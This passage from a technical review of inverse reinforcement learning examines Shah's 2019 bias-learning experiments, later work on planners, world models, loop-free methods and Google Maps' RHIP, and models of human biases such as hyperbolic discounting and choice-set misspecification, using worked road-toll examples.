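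To score an inferred reward, the researchers computed the optimal policy for it and measured how much of the true reward that policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that this mostly tests whether the algorithm has found the single best square. Smaller rewards matter less, and mainly when they lie on the way to that square.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, and used it to infer rewards without adjusting for bias. These baselines therefore have the same imperfect planner as the two algorithms, which makes the comparison fair but the baselines worse than ordinary IRL.

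| Method | All 12 demonstrators | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimality) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
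| Exact planner in place of the network | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

The overall averages come from the paper, and the last two columns average its figures for the individual demonstrators.

The impossibility result mattered in practice. Without the optimal starting point, Algorithm 2 collected about as much reward as it would have by optimising random numbers. A variant that adjusted the network and the rewards in turn, rather than together, did slightly worse, at −3.9%. But a fairly weak assumption was enough to fix this. Shah had no compelling explanation for why training that began near the optimal planner never reached the perverse one, which differs only by a change of sign.

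Both algorithms beat both baselines on average, but they gained almost nothing from learning systematic biases, which was the project's aim. On the five demonstrators with a systematic bias and no noise, the algorithms averaged 86.5% and 86.6%, while the network that assumed optimality averaged 86.4%.

Most of the advantage came from handling noise. Assuming optimality was disastrous for several noisy demonstrators, and assuming Boltzmann rationality worked badly for those without noise. The two algorithms adapted to either kind. That is useful when it's unclear whether a demonstrator is noisy, but it's less of an achievement than correcting a bias.

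The only clear success with bias came on the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated types, where Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann baseline. Algorithm 2 scored 75.8% and 77.0% on these two types, and they account for all of Algorithm 1's lead over it. Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead on the other ten demonstrators, which surprised Shah, who had expected the known rewards to help much more.

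### Does the planner's error dwarf the benefit?

According to the paper's abstract, the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning a planner. Shah's third claim, about the need for better planners, depends on this finding.

In a test where the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered a reward worth 98.1% of the maximum, and Algorithm 1 recovered one worth 86.9%. A network built on the correct assumption that the demonstrator was optimal scored 87.3%, so nearly all of the 11-point gap between the exact planner and Algorithm 1 comes from using a network rather than from having to learn the person's planner. The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in its full results that figure belongs to a variant that alternates between training the network and the rewards. The version described as Algorithm 2 scored 88.5%, which doesn't change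 the conclusion.

Across all the demonstrators, though, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, well below both algorithms, and it scored 8.7% on the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. This is probably because it seems to have assumed that people are almost perfect, which would mean that a person who made a random misstep must have wanted to go that way. The network that assumed optimality did about as badly on the same demonstrators, scoring 8.5% on the Boltzmann-rational one.

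So an exact planner doesn't beat a learned one in general. The averages also don't support the word "dwarfed", since using the network lost about 11 points, while Algorithm 1 gained 10 over the Boltzmann assumption and 22 over the assumption of optimality.

The claim makes more sense for someone who already knows roughly how noisy the person is. Choosing the better of the two standard assumptions for each demonstrator would give an average of 85.7%. Algorithm 1 improves on that by 4 points and Algorithm 2 by less than 1, and both gains are small compared with a loss of 11 points. The case is even clearer for noise-free demonstrators. The exact planner averaged 95.3% on the five biased noise-free demonstrators, about 9 points more than either algorithm, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal.

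The experiment didn't test an exact planner that allows for noise, which is what ordinary IRL usually provides. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the network version. He is probably right, since the bad results of the exact planner that was tested seem to come from assuming no noise rather than from its planning. Without that test, the claim that ordinary IRL would have beaten the new algorithms on these noisy demonstrators is a reasonable guess.

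### Good predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids, with the rewards in the same places and the walls moved. Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point predicted best, even though the rewards it inferred were useless. It got about 69% of actions right on average, compared with 60% for Algorithm 1 and 61% for the full Algorithm 2.

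This is an example of the impossibility result. The network and the reward only had to fit the behaviour as a pair, so the reward didn't have to work with any other planner. When a proper planner used it, the result was nonsense. The score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so unless the table contains an error, the choice of demonstrator seems to have made no difference.

By contrast, the exact planner predicted about 24% of actions correctly, when random guessing among five would get 20%, but it recovered almost the whole reward with the optimal demonstrator. Ties between equally good actions lower every method's accuracy, so they can't explain why this one predicted so much worse than the others.

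Correctly predicting someone's behaviour, even in a new situation, is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned what they want. This is a problem for any test on real people, because we can observe their behaviour but not their true reward.

### How far the simulated people resemble real ones

All twelve demonstrators ran a version of value iteration, the algorithm that the network imitates, so the network had a better chance than it would with a person whose mistakes arise in another way. Filan objected that many human biases are false beliefs about the situation, whereas the setup starts from an accurate model of the world and puts the error in the planning. Shah answered that a planner can also represent a false belief by distorting the accurate model before it plans. But he conceded that this differs from a person misreading each new situation, because his network could learn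 one distorted rule for how moves work and would apply it in every grid.

Shah and his co-authors said the main limitation was the lack of real people and realistic tasks. They used simulation because it gave them a true reward to check against and far more demonstrations than they could have collected from people.

### Tests since 2019

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Supervised Reward Inference*, still with simulated people. They ran the same gridworld benchmark with 30 trials and added a simpler method. Like Algorithm 1, it needs examples in which both the behaviour and the reward are known, but it trains a network to infer the reward directly from a policy, without learning a planner.

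The direct method matched or beat Algorithm 1 and came close to the maximum score on every type of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from avoiding the planner, since Algorithm 1 has to approximate the person with a network and then solve a second problem by running that network backwards. If so, the 2019 results understated how much a system could learn from known rewards, and progress didn't have to wait for better planners.

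They also tried a version of the method on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrations for a pick-and-place task were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the target without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Cloning, GAIL and AIRL made no progress. In another test, the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The method still inferred good rewards after seeing enough examples of what the demonstrator wanted and what he did.

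However, the method needs many examples. The standard set-up used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 scored states each, or 12.8 million scores, which is too many for a person to supply, though a simulator can. When the robot only had to reach a point, 80 tasks with 1,000 scores each still gave fairly good results. The learned reward sometimes had loopholes when the scored states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go. The method also needs new behaviour to come from the same kind of person as the examples, and it can't replace Algorithm 2 when no rewards are known.

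Nobody appears to have published a test of either 2019 algorithm on real people. In the nearest work that Schwarzer and colleagues cite, several studies from 2017 to 2023, researchers gave people tasks with known rewards and used their behaviour to estimate things such as how noisy their choices were, what they believed about the effect of their actions, or how skilled they were at a driving task. These studies show that known-reward tasks are feasible with people. But the researchers chose the form of the bias in advance and fitted a few numbers, whereas Shah's algorithms were supposed to discover the form as well.

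*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar impossibility result for an ordinary bias, which gives less reason to dismiss the original result as depending on absurd planners. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from experience how often each one turns out well, but sometimes misperceives the outcome.

Suppose the old bridge is clear on 80% of days and the motorway on 40%, and a driver remembers half of all jams as clear runs. To him, the old bridge seems clear 90% of the time and the motorway 70%. An unbiased driver in a town where those were the true figures would make the same choices with the same probabilities, if both drivers began with the same beliefs and learned by the same rule. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than chance at telling which driver is biased, but one who also sees the traffic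 has more evidence. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for a navigation company than for a chatbot that never finds out how its advice worked out.

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by interfering with the outcomes a person sees. In their model, a person with this bias gives less weight to an option's bad outcomes the more he already favours it. If the observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it and a biased one keeps choosing it. They prove that when the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures distinguishes the two with any required reliability. The users in the proof are mathematical models, and the experiments used simulations and a language model. An app that used the test on real drivers would have to send them into traffic jams deliberately. Whether watching alone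 could ever detect this bias is still an open question.

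## How good must the planner be?

Using a neural network in place of an exact planner cost Shah's algorithms about 11 points in the 2019 experiment, and his third claim was that such methods need much better differentiable planners. But an IRL method can need a planner to be good in three separate ways:

- *Accurate*, so that its plans really follow from the reward and the model of the person.
- *Fast*, because most methods plan again after every change to the reward.
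- *Differentiable*, so that a computer can calculate how a small change in the reward would alter the plan.

Nearly every method needs accuracy and speed. Far fewer need differentiability.

### How a planning error becomes a wrong reward

IRL compares what people did with what the planner would do, and changes the reward until the two match. It therefore treats every mismatch as an error in the reward. If the error is in the planner, IRL learns a wrong reward that compensates for it.

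In the earlier example of three roads to the office, road A takes 10 minutes and has a toll, while B and C are free and take 15 and 20 minutes. Of 100 drivers, 30 take A, 60 take B and 10 take C, which means that they treat the toll like 6.9 extra minutes. If the planner fails to find road A in half of its searches, it will send only 15 drivers down that road, even with the right reward. To match the 30 drivers who actually take road A, the algorithm lowers its estimate of how much drivers mind the toll from 6.9 minutes to 3.4.

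The fit looks perfect because the faulty planner now reproduces the drivers' choices exactly. But with this reward, a planner that always finds road A would send 60 drivers down it, and an app would recommend the new tunnel, which saves four minutes for the same toll, to people who mostly prefer the free road.

An accurate planner here is one that plans as the person does, mistakes included. The exact planner in the 2019 experiment did badly on noisy demonstrators, probably because it modeled them as nearly perfect. Perfect planning is useful later, when the system acts on the reward it has learned.

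The planner needs to be fast because it has to run again for every correction. If each run takes a minute, 20,000 corrections take about two weeks. Without a map or a simulator's rules to search, reinforcement learning has to do the planning, and one run can take far longer than a minute.

Ordinary IRL doesn't need a differentiable planner. The maximum-entropy gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's, so the algorithm needs only the planner's output. It can therefore use a shortest-path search, which has no useful gradient because the best route stays the same as the toll rises and then suddenly jumps to another road. Shah's algorithms did need a differentiable planner, because they had to adjust the planner itself. His third claim is therefore about learning biases, and slow progress on differentiable planners need not have held back the rest of IRL.

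### Deeper planning networks

The value iteration network that Shah and his colleagues used spreads information by about one square per round. It works on small grids but fails on large ones. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's success rate in a 35×35 maze falls to zero once the route is longer than 60 steps.

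The DT-VIN paper traces the failure to two causes. One is that the original network uses the same movement weights on every square, although stepping into a wall and stepping into open space have very different results. DT-VIN adds a small layer that sets the weights at each position based on the surrounding squares.

The other cause is depth, because each round is a layer of the network, a long route needs many rounds, and in a very deep network the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers. But if the shortest route through a maze has 50 steps, 50 rounds should be enough for the network to find the right first move. DT-VIN therefore directly corrects a selection of the layers from that point onwards, rather than relying on the signal from the last one. It also forces the movement weights on each square to behave like probabilities, because without that change the numbers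 grew until training broke down.

The table gives the percentage of mazes in which each network reached the goal at its best-performing depth. GPPN and Highway VIN are earlier attempts to improve on the original VIN.

| Network | 35×35, routes up to 100 steps | 35×35, 200–300 steps | 100×100, up to 600 steps | 100×100, 1,200–1,800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (VIN) | 68.4 | 0 | 45.1 | 0 |
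| GPPN | 95.7 | 0 | 75.7 | 0 |
| Highway VIN | 90.7 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 0 |
| DT-VIN | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

The improvement on these mazes is very large, and DT-VIN also did best in a 3D game where a separate network inferred the map from first-person images. However, DT-VIN needs more computation, and its training requires the length of the shortest route for every example. The networks learned from 25,000 mazes with known solutions.

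DT-VIN would probably have closed much of the 11-point gap in 2019. Shah's grids were only 14×14, and he suspected that his 10 rounds were too few. Algorithm 2 could also have supplied the solved examples, since it generates optimal policies for its own random tasks. But the DT-VIN experiments tested only planning a route to a known goal, and nobody used the network to infer a reward from behaviour. A more flexible planner may also make bias learning harder in one respect, because a network that can explain more behaviour by itself leaves less for the reward to explain. The impossibility result was about this freedom to attribute behaviour to the planner instead of the reward.

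### Learned world models

Value iteration networks suit problems that look like a grid. For a robot arm, researchers can instead train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes uses for these models, including searching through predicted futures before each decision and using the model as a simulator to train a policy. Both can reduce the number of attempts needed in the real world.

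A world model can also be differentiable, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) uses this property to train a second network that improves rough plans. The strongest alternative in the paper's tests was the cross-entropy method, which generates many random plans, keeps the best and generates more like them. On navigation from images, arm reaching and robotic manipulation, the trained planner matched or beat existing planners. It used a thousandth as many simulated attempts as the cross-entropy method and planned up to 67 times faster when many planners ran at once.

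This is close to the planner Shah wanted: learned, fast and trained by gradients. However, its predictions are only as accurate as the world model, and small errors build up when each prediction starts from the last one. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) tests an agent that has to go through a door into another room. The agent reached goals 100 steps away 36% of the time with a model that predicts one step at a time, and 68% of the time with a model that can predict jumps of different lengths, though each figure is for the best of three planners in that setting. An IRL method would distort the reward to compensate for such prediction errors, as it does when a planner misses road A.

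Researchers have begun to use world models for IRL. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) introduced MPAIL2, which learns from recordings of what a robot would see during a task, with no record of the actions. While the robot practises, MPAIL2 learns a compressed description of the scene, a world model, a reward, a value function and a policy, and its planner uses all of them. Nobody has to write down the rules of the environment, but the reward now depends on several other components that the algorithm is still learning.

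### Starting where the expert was

Better planners make each round of planning cheaper. Another approach is to give the planner an easier problem.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that imitating an expert ought to be easier than learning a task from nothing, yet ordinary IRL does the latter many times over in order to imitate. For example, with three possible turns at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion routes. If only one of them earns a reward, a learner that explores from the start may have to try a large share of them, and it has to begin again when the reward changes. Swamy and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task.

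But the demonstrations already show which states a good policy passes through. One algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It starts the learner where the expert was just before the last step and finds a good last step. It then moves back one step at a time, keeping the later steps fixed, until it reaches the beginning. A 20-step task becomes 20 small problems, and the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the length of the task. A second algorithm starts the learner at random points along the demonstrations and trains a single policy for the whole task.

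The phrase "without reinforcement learning" in the title is a slight overstatement. The learner still tries actions and observes the results, but it no longer has to explore the whole environment.

Starting the learner from the expert's positions has two drawbacks. The learner gets little practice at recovering from its own early mistakes, so in the worst case its loss grows with the square of the task's length. Making a task ten times as long could multiply the loss by a hundred, compared with ten for ordinary IRL. The method also requires a way to put the learner in any chosen state. That is easy in most simulators, but nobody can start a real car in the middle of a junction at 50 km/h with the traffic just as it was for the expert.

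To limit the first problem, Swamy and colleagues developed FILTER, a method that mixes the two kinds of start. Given 25 demonstrations, it found good policies significantly faster than a much-improved version of GAIL in four of five simulated environments. An even mix worked best for simulated walking, while starting only from the expert's states worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. Plain copying had matched the expert on the walking tasks, so the researchers made them harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones.

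Researchers later tried to get the same benefit without resetting the learner. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes assuming that unfamiliar actions have low value, which keeps the learner close to what the expert did. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's recorded steps to the learner's own experience and uses the expert's next action when estimating values. This method reached expert performance much faster on standard simulated robots. Both methods rely on the demonstrations to locate good states, so they help little in places the expert never went.

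### Doing without the loop

A more drastic solution is to stop alternating between reward and policy. Soft value iteration starts with the reward *r* and computes *Q*, the value of each action, *V*, the value of each state, and a policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, turned this round. They train one network to represent *Q*, get *V* and the policy from it by the usual formulas, and then work out the reward:

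*r* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*V*(*s*′)

This is simple subtraction. If a turn has a *Q* of −8, the road it leads to has a *V* of −6 and there is no discounting, then the turn itself must cost 2. Each change to *Q* changes the policy and the reward together, so the algorithm never has to solve a planning problem from the beginning. (When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints, it can't compute *V* exactly and trains a separate policy network alongside *Q*.)

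IQ-Learn imitated the expert very well. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On another simulated robot, Hopper, its learned reward had a 0.99 correlation with the true reward.

But that correlation comes from the environment in which the network trained, and people usually want a reward so they can use it elsewhere. *Q* mixes what the driver wants with where each turn leads. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards they recover depend on how the environment works, which makes them hard to transfer. Swamy and colleagues add that such a method uses data and computation to learn how the environment works, only to remove that knowledge again, and may infer different rewards from the same expert in different environments. These problems matter little to someone who only wants to copy behaviour.

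Researchers are still trying to get rid of the loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The algorithm uses the network's information about which small changes would make an action more typical of the expert to recover values and then a reward, training each part only once. In its designers' tests, the rewards matched or beat those of the best existing methods, and training took much less time. The method uses only recorded data, so it can't try an action to see what happens when the recordings leave the result unclear.

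Other methods keep the loop but make it more efficient. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how a change to the reward would affect the policy that results from training on it. A compressed form of that calculation cut peak memory by a factor of up to 1.31 on one task and ran 1.29 times as fast on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. To compare the quality of the rewards, the researchers gave every method 24 hours of training. Savings of less than a quarter were still worth publishing, which suggests that the inner step's computing demands still matter.

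### Planning on 200 million roads

Unlike IQ-Learn, Google's researchers kept the planner and found ways to run it on a map of the whole world. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* covers 200 million states and 110 million training trips. The trips came from two weeks of people using the app's navigation and exclude those with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length. The average drive was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 stretches of road.

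Each destination creates a slightly different planning problem, a setup researchers call *goal conditioning*. Google used the same road rewards for every trip and changed only the end point, where the car stops and collects no further reward. Answering a request then takes only a fast search through stored rewards. A method such as IQ-Learn would have had to learn far more, because it learns *Q*, which depends on the destination, just as a policy does.

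Planning takes a lot of compute during training. The researchers divided the world into regions and gave each one its own reward model, or *expert*, which trained on local trips in parallel with the others. Road preferences were partly local. The Barcelona expert did 9.1% worse in Syracuse than the Syracuse expert, although the Nottingham expert did slightly better in Barcelona than the local one.

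They also compressed the map in two ways:

- *Splitting.* Computers store the map as a table with the same number of slots for every junction, so one junction with many exits forces empty slots on all the others. Splitting it into several simpler junctions removes the waste and loses nothing.
- *Merging.* If a stretch of road leads to only one other, the driver has no choice to make, and the two can become one. This is exact for simple rewards and approximate for neural networks.

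In a test region, the table shrank from 124,402 rows of about 4.9 slots to 84,944 rows of 3. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on route quality. At those speeds, 40,000 updates would take about 11 hours instead of 30.

### Receding Horizon Inverse Planning

The main new algorithm, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning* (RHIP), saves effort by planning carefully near the driver and roughly further away. A number *H*, the horizon, sets how many steps count as near. For each recorded trip, RHIP does the following:

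1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, finds the best total reward from every road to the destination.
2. Starting from those totals, RHIP runs *H* rounds of soft value iteration. This gives the probability of each turn for a driver who doesn't always choose the best one.
3. From each point on the recorded trip, it follows those probabilities for *H* steps, spreading imaginary traffic over the nearby roads.
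4. From wherever that traffic ends up, it takes the single best route to the destination, which Dijkstra's algorithm has already found.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with the driver's real next turn in place of the model's first one. Roads that get more traffic in this version gain reward, and roads that get less lose it.

Different values of *H* reproduce older methods. When *H* is 0, the planner assumes that drivers always take the best route, as margin methods do. When *H* is 1, it assumes that they may make a mistake only at the current junction, as standard Bayesian IRL does. When *H* has no limit, the method becomes maximum entropy IRL.

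Ordinary maximum entropy starts with a value only at the destination and spreads it one road per round, so a trip of 100 roads needs at least 100 rounds. Starting from Dijkstra's totals instead made training 16% faster, and the routes were just as good.

A finite horizon also avoids a failure of maximum entropy. If every junction has three exits, the number of possible routes, including loops, roughly triples with each extra road. Unless each extra road cuts a route's weight to less than a third, the total weight grows without limit as longer loops are added, and the calculation doesn't converge. In Google's tests, this tended to happen when rewards were close to zero, and the team had to set up and stop the training carefully to prevent it.

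With *H* at 10, RHIP planned less thoroughly than maximum entropy, yet it trained 70% faster and gave slightly better routes. The researchers suspect that real drivers plan in much the same way, weighing the turns just ahead and considering the rest only roughly, which would make the shorter horizon a more accurate model of them.

### Where the improvement came from

Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years, which is about a day's work for 500 graphics processors. Google measured how often the app's best route exactly matched the one the driver took. For driving, this rose from 42.83% with the existing hand-tuned rewards to 49.58%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, it rose from 44.75% to 55.64%, but only in nine test cities. (Announcing the results for Google, Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, calls both gains global, but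 the paper notes that worldwide two-wheeler data were unavailable.)

An exact match is a strict test, since one different side street counts as a failure. The average overlap between the suggested and actual driving routes rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the old suggestions that failed the strict test were already nearly right. The drivers were also using the app's navigation, so their routes partly reflect Google's own directions.

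The full results for the nine cities show that little of the gain depended on the choice of IRL algorithm. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for driving. The hand-tuned rewards scored 42.7% on the same test.

| Algorithm | Linear reward | Neural network | Separate adjustment for every road | Network plus adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin method | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
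| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Replacing the simplest reward with the richest added 4.8 points for RHIP, whereas replacing maximum entropy with RHIP added 0.2 when both used the richest reward. The researchers call RHIP's lead statistically significant, but the *p*-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual limit of 0.05. Their test treated the two methods' results as independent although both came from the same trips, which probably made the *p*-values too high. The choice of planner mattered more in the case of the margin method, which allows for no random mistakes and trailed the others by about three points with three of the four kinds of reward.

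RHIP therefore helped mostly by speeding up training with a very large reward model. Most of the improvement came from the size of that model.

Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments for individual roads, which are powerful because they can correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent people on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers used the road all the time, so the algorithm learned a large positive adjustment for it. This is an improvement, but it has more to do with the gate than with what drivers want, and it wouldn't help anyone choose a route in another town. The researchers did not measure how much of the gain came from corrections like this.

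Every model started from the hand-tuned reward formula, which combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The initial weights were within 2% of that formula, and the adjustments for individual roads started at zero. Google's experience is therefore good evidence that IRL can improve a sensible hand-written reward, but much weaker evidence that it can replace one.

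Some of the learned preferences will also be wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, the model's predictions of travel time don't change with the day's traffic, so if many drivers avoid a motorway because of the Friday jam, the algorithm may learn that people dislike the motorway.

Barnes says the 360-million-parameter model did well in live experiments that compared it with the existing system for real users, but he gives no figures. The paper also describes a successful application in Google Maps and a design that uses the learned rewards to answer routing requests. Neither account gives a date for a full launch, and both are too old to show whether Google Maps still uses these rewards in 2026.

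### Why roads are a favourable case

Route planning has almost everything that makes the inner step easy to compute. The map is known in advance, and a turn nearly always leads where the map says it will. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route exactly, without trial and error. The driver has typed in the destination, so the goal is known. And millions of people produce demonstrations every day in the course of their normal driving.

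Tasks that sound similar can lack most of this. Choosing a route needs a map, but steering a car along it needs a model of how other drivers and pedestrians will behave, which depends partly on what the car does. In medicine, the same treatment can help one patient and harm another, doctors see only part of the patient's condition, and nobody can try random treatments to see what happens. A robot that wipes tables has no exact rules for how a wet cloth moves crumbs, and it may have 20 demonstrations to learn from instead of 110 million.

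Some of Google's methods would carry over to other problems. Map compression also works when outcomes are partly random, and regional experts can work for any problem that splits into separate regions. But RHIP needs a fast way to compute the best total reward from every state each time the reward changes. For the robot with the cloth, reinforcement learning or a learned world model would have to replace Dijkstra's algorithm, and planning would again be slow, inaccurate or both.

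## Is it better to assume a specific bias than to learn one?

Shah's fourth claim was that, in the near term, assuming a specific bias model would probably work better than learning the biases from data. His experiment suggested the same, since his algorithms gained almost nothing from learning systematic biases. But researchers have to choose the model, and people's real mistakes are more complicated than any formula. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats adding detail by hand and learning from data as two ways to reduce the mismatch between the model and people's actual behavior, and tries to establish how much of it researchers have to remove.

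### The main bias models

Ordinary value iteration describes how a rational person plans. It repeatedly updates the value of each state:

*V*(*s*) ← the largest, over all actions, of Σ *P*(*s*′) × (*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)),

where *P*(*s*′) is the probability that the action leads to *s*′. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write many known biases as a change to one part of this formula:

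| Bias | Change to the formula | Effect of the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Stop after *h* updates | With *h* at 1, only the immediate reward counts |
| Loss aversion | Replace a gain of *x* with ln(1 + *x*) and a loss of *x* with −*c* ln(1 + *x*) | A higher *c* makes losses weigh more |
| Illusion of control | Raise every probability to the power *n*, then rescale | Above 1, likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
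| Optimism | Multiply every probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescale | Above 0, good outcomes seem likelier; below 0, bad ones do |

The short horizon is a close relative of Google's RHIP, which did slightly better when it planned carefully for only ten steps.

The illusion of control is one kind of false belief about how the world works. If the old bridge lifts for boats one time in ten and *n* is 2, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01. After rescaling them to sum to 1, the driver expects to get stuck about one time in 82. Other false beliefs can be modeled the same way, with a planner that uses the probabilities the person believes instead of the true ones.

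The loss-aversion formula also builds in an attitude to risk. A sure gain of 5 is worth ln 6, or 1.79, while an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 1.20, so the person takes the sure gain. With losses the signs reverse, so the person prefers an even chance of losing 10 or nothing to a sure loss of 5. Because the formula applies to each reward separately, a loss counts for more when it is split into parts. With *c* at 2, one delay of ten minutes counts as a loss of 4.8, but ten delays of one minute count as 13.9. Some drivers may feel that way, but anyone who uses the formula assumes that they do.

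Chan and colleagues tested these models only on simulated people. Other researchers have built IRL methods around a single bias. Singh and colleagues allowed for people's attitudes to risk in 2018, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). The same year, Reddy and colleagues found that learning a person's false beliefs about the effects of actions made the inferred reward more accurate.

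### Temptation

*Hyperbolic discounting* describes people who make plans and then abandon them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model it in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by multiplying a reward that is *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them now. But they value $110 in 31 days at $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on day 30. An ordinary discount factor never produces this reversal, because each extra day reduces a reward by the same proportion.

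Suppose Alice is four minutes from a vegetarian café worth 10 to her, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop that is two minutes away and worth 4. With *k* at 1 per minute, the café is worth 10/5 = 2 from where she stands and the doughnuts are worth 4/3 = 1.33, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

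Alice is naive, like some of Shah's simulated people, and doesn't foresee that she will give in. A sophisticated person would foresee giving in, so if a route that avoids the shop takes five minutes, she would choose it, because its value of 10/6 = 1.67 is higher than the value of ending up with doughnuts.

A method that allows only for random mistakes would take Alice's stop as evidence that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues instead wrote a program that computes the probabilities of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise. In one test, a fictional person went to the doughnut shop twice and took a detour to the café once. The program gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café.

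Real people took part in these experiments, but as judges of a fictional person's behaviour:

- When 120 people rated explanations for walks like Alice's, knowing that she had preferred the café before, they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- When 71 others wrote their own explanations without that background, they mostly mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences, with temptation behind. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.
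- Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hardly distinguishable from an even split.

A fictional person has no true preferences to check against, so the experiments show only that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do. That is still useful, because Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people share assumptions about how to interpret behaviour and that a learning system needs some too.

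### Half the drivers never consider the toll road

All these models assume that the person considered every option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because he never notices the cheaper, fuller packet next to it. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

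The same thing can happen with the three roads to the office. Road A is fast but has a toll. Of 100 drivers, 30 took A, 60 took B and 10 took C. If every driver considered all three roads, they treat the toll like 6.9 extra minutes. Now suppose half of them never think of road A.

1. The 30 drivers on road A all come from the 50 who considered it, so 60% of that group chose it.
2. In both groups, six times as many drivers take B as C, so the cost of a minute, *a*, is still 0.358. The rest of the aware group therefore splits into 34.3% on B and 5.7% on C.
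3. Among aware drivers, A is 60/34.3 = 1.75 times as popular as B. So exp(5*a* − *b*) = 1.75, and the cost of the toll, *b*, is 5*a* − ln(1.75) = 1.232.

Dividing *b* by *a* gives 3.4 minutes. Nobody's behaviour has changed, but the toll now seems to bother the drivers half as much. (A planner that missed road A in half of its searches gave the same figure in the previous section. It was wrong there because the drivers knew about the road, but it would be the right model of these drivers.)

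Whether an app should recommend the new tunnel, which saves four minutes for the same toll, depends on this difference. The table shows how much the answer changes with the assumption. Every row fits the 30/60/10 split exactly, and the last column shows the case where every driver considers the tunnel.

| Share who considered road A | Toll is worth | Predicted share taking the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
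| 100% | 6.9 minutes | 26% |
| 60% | 4.6 minutes | 45% |
| 50% | 3.4 minutes | 55% |
| 40% | 1.5 minutes | 71% |
| 35% | −0.4 minutes | 83% |

If the true figure is 50%, assuming 40% or 60% gets closer to the right toll than ignoring the problem does. Assuming 35% is worse than ignoring it, and implies that drivers enjoy paying.

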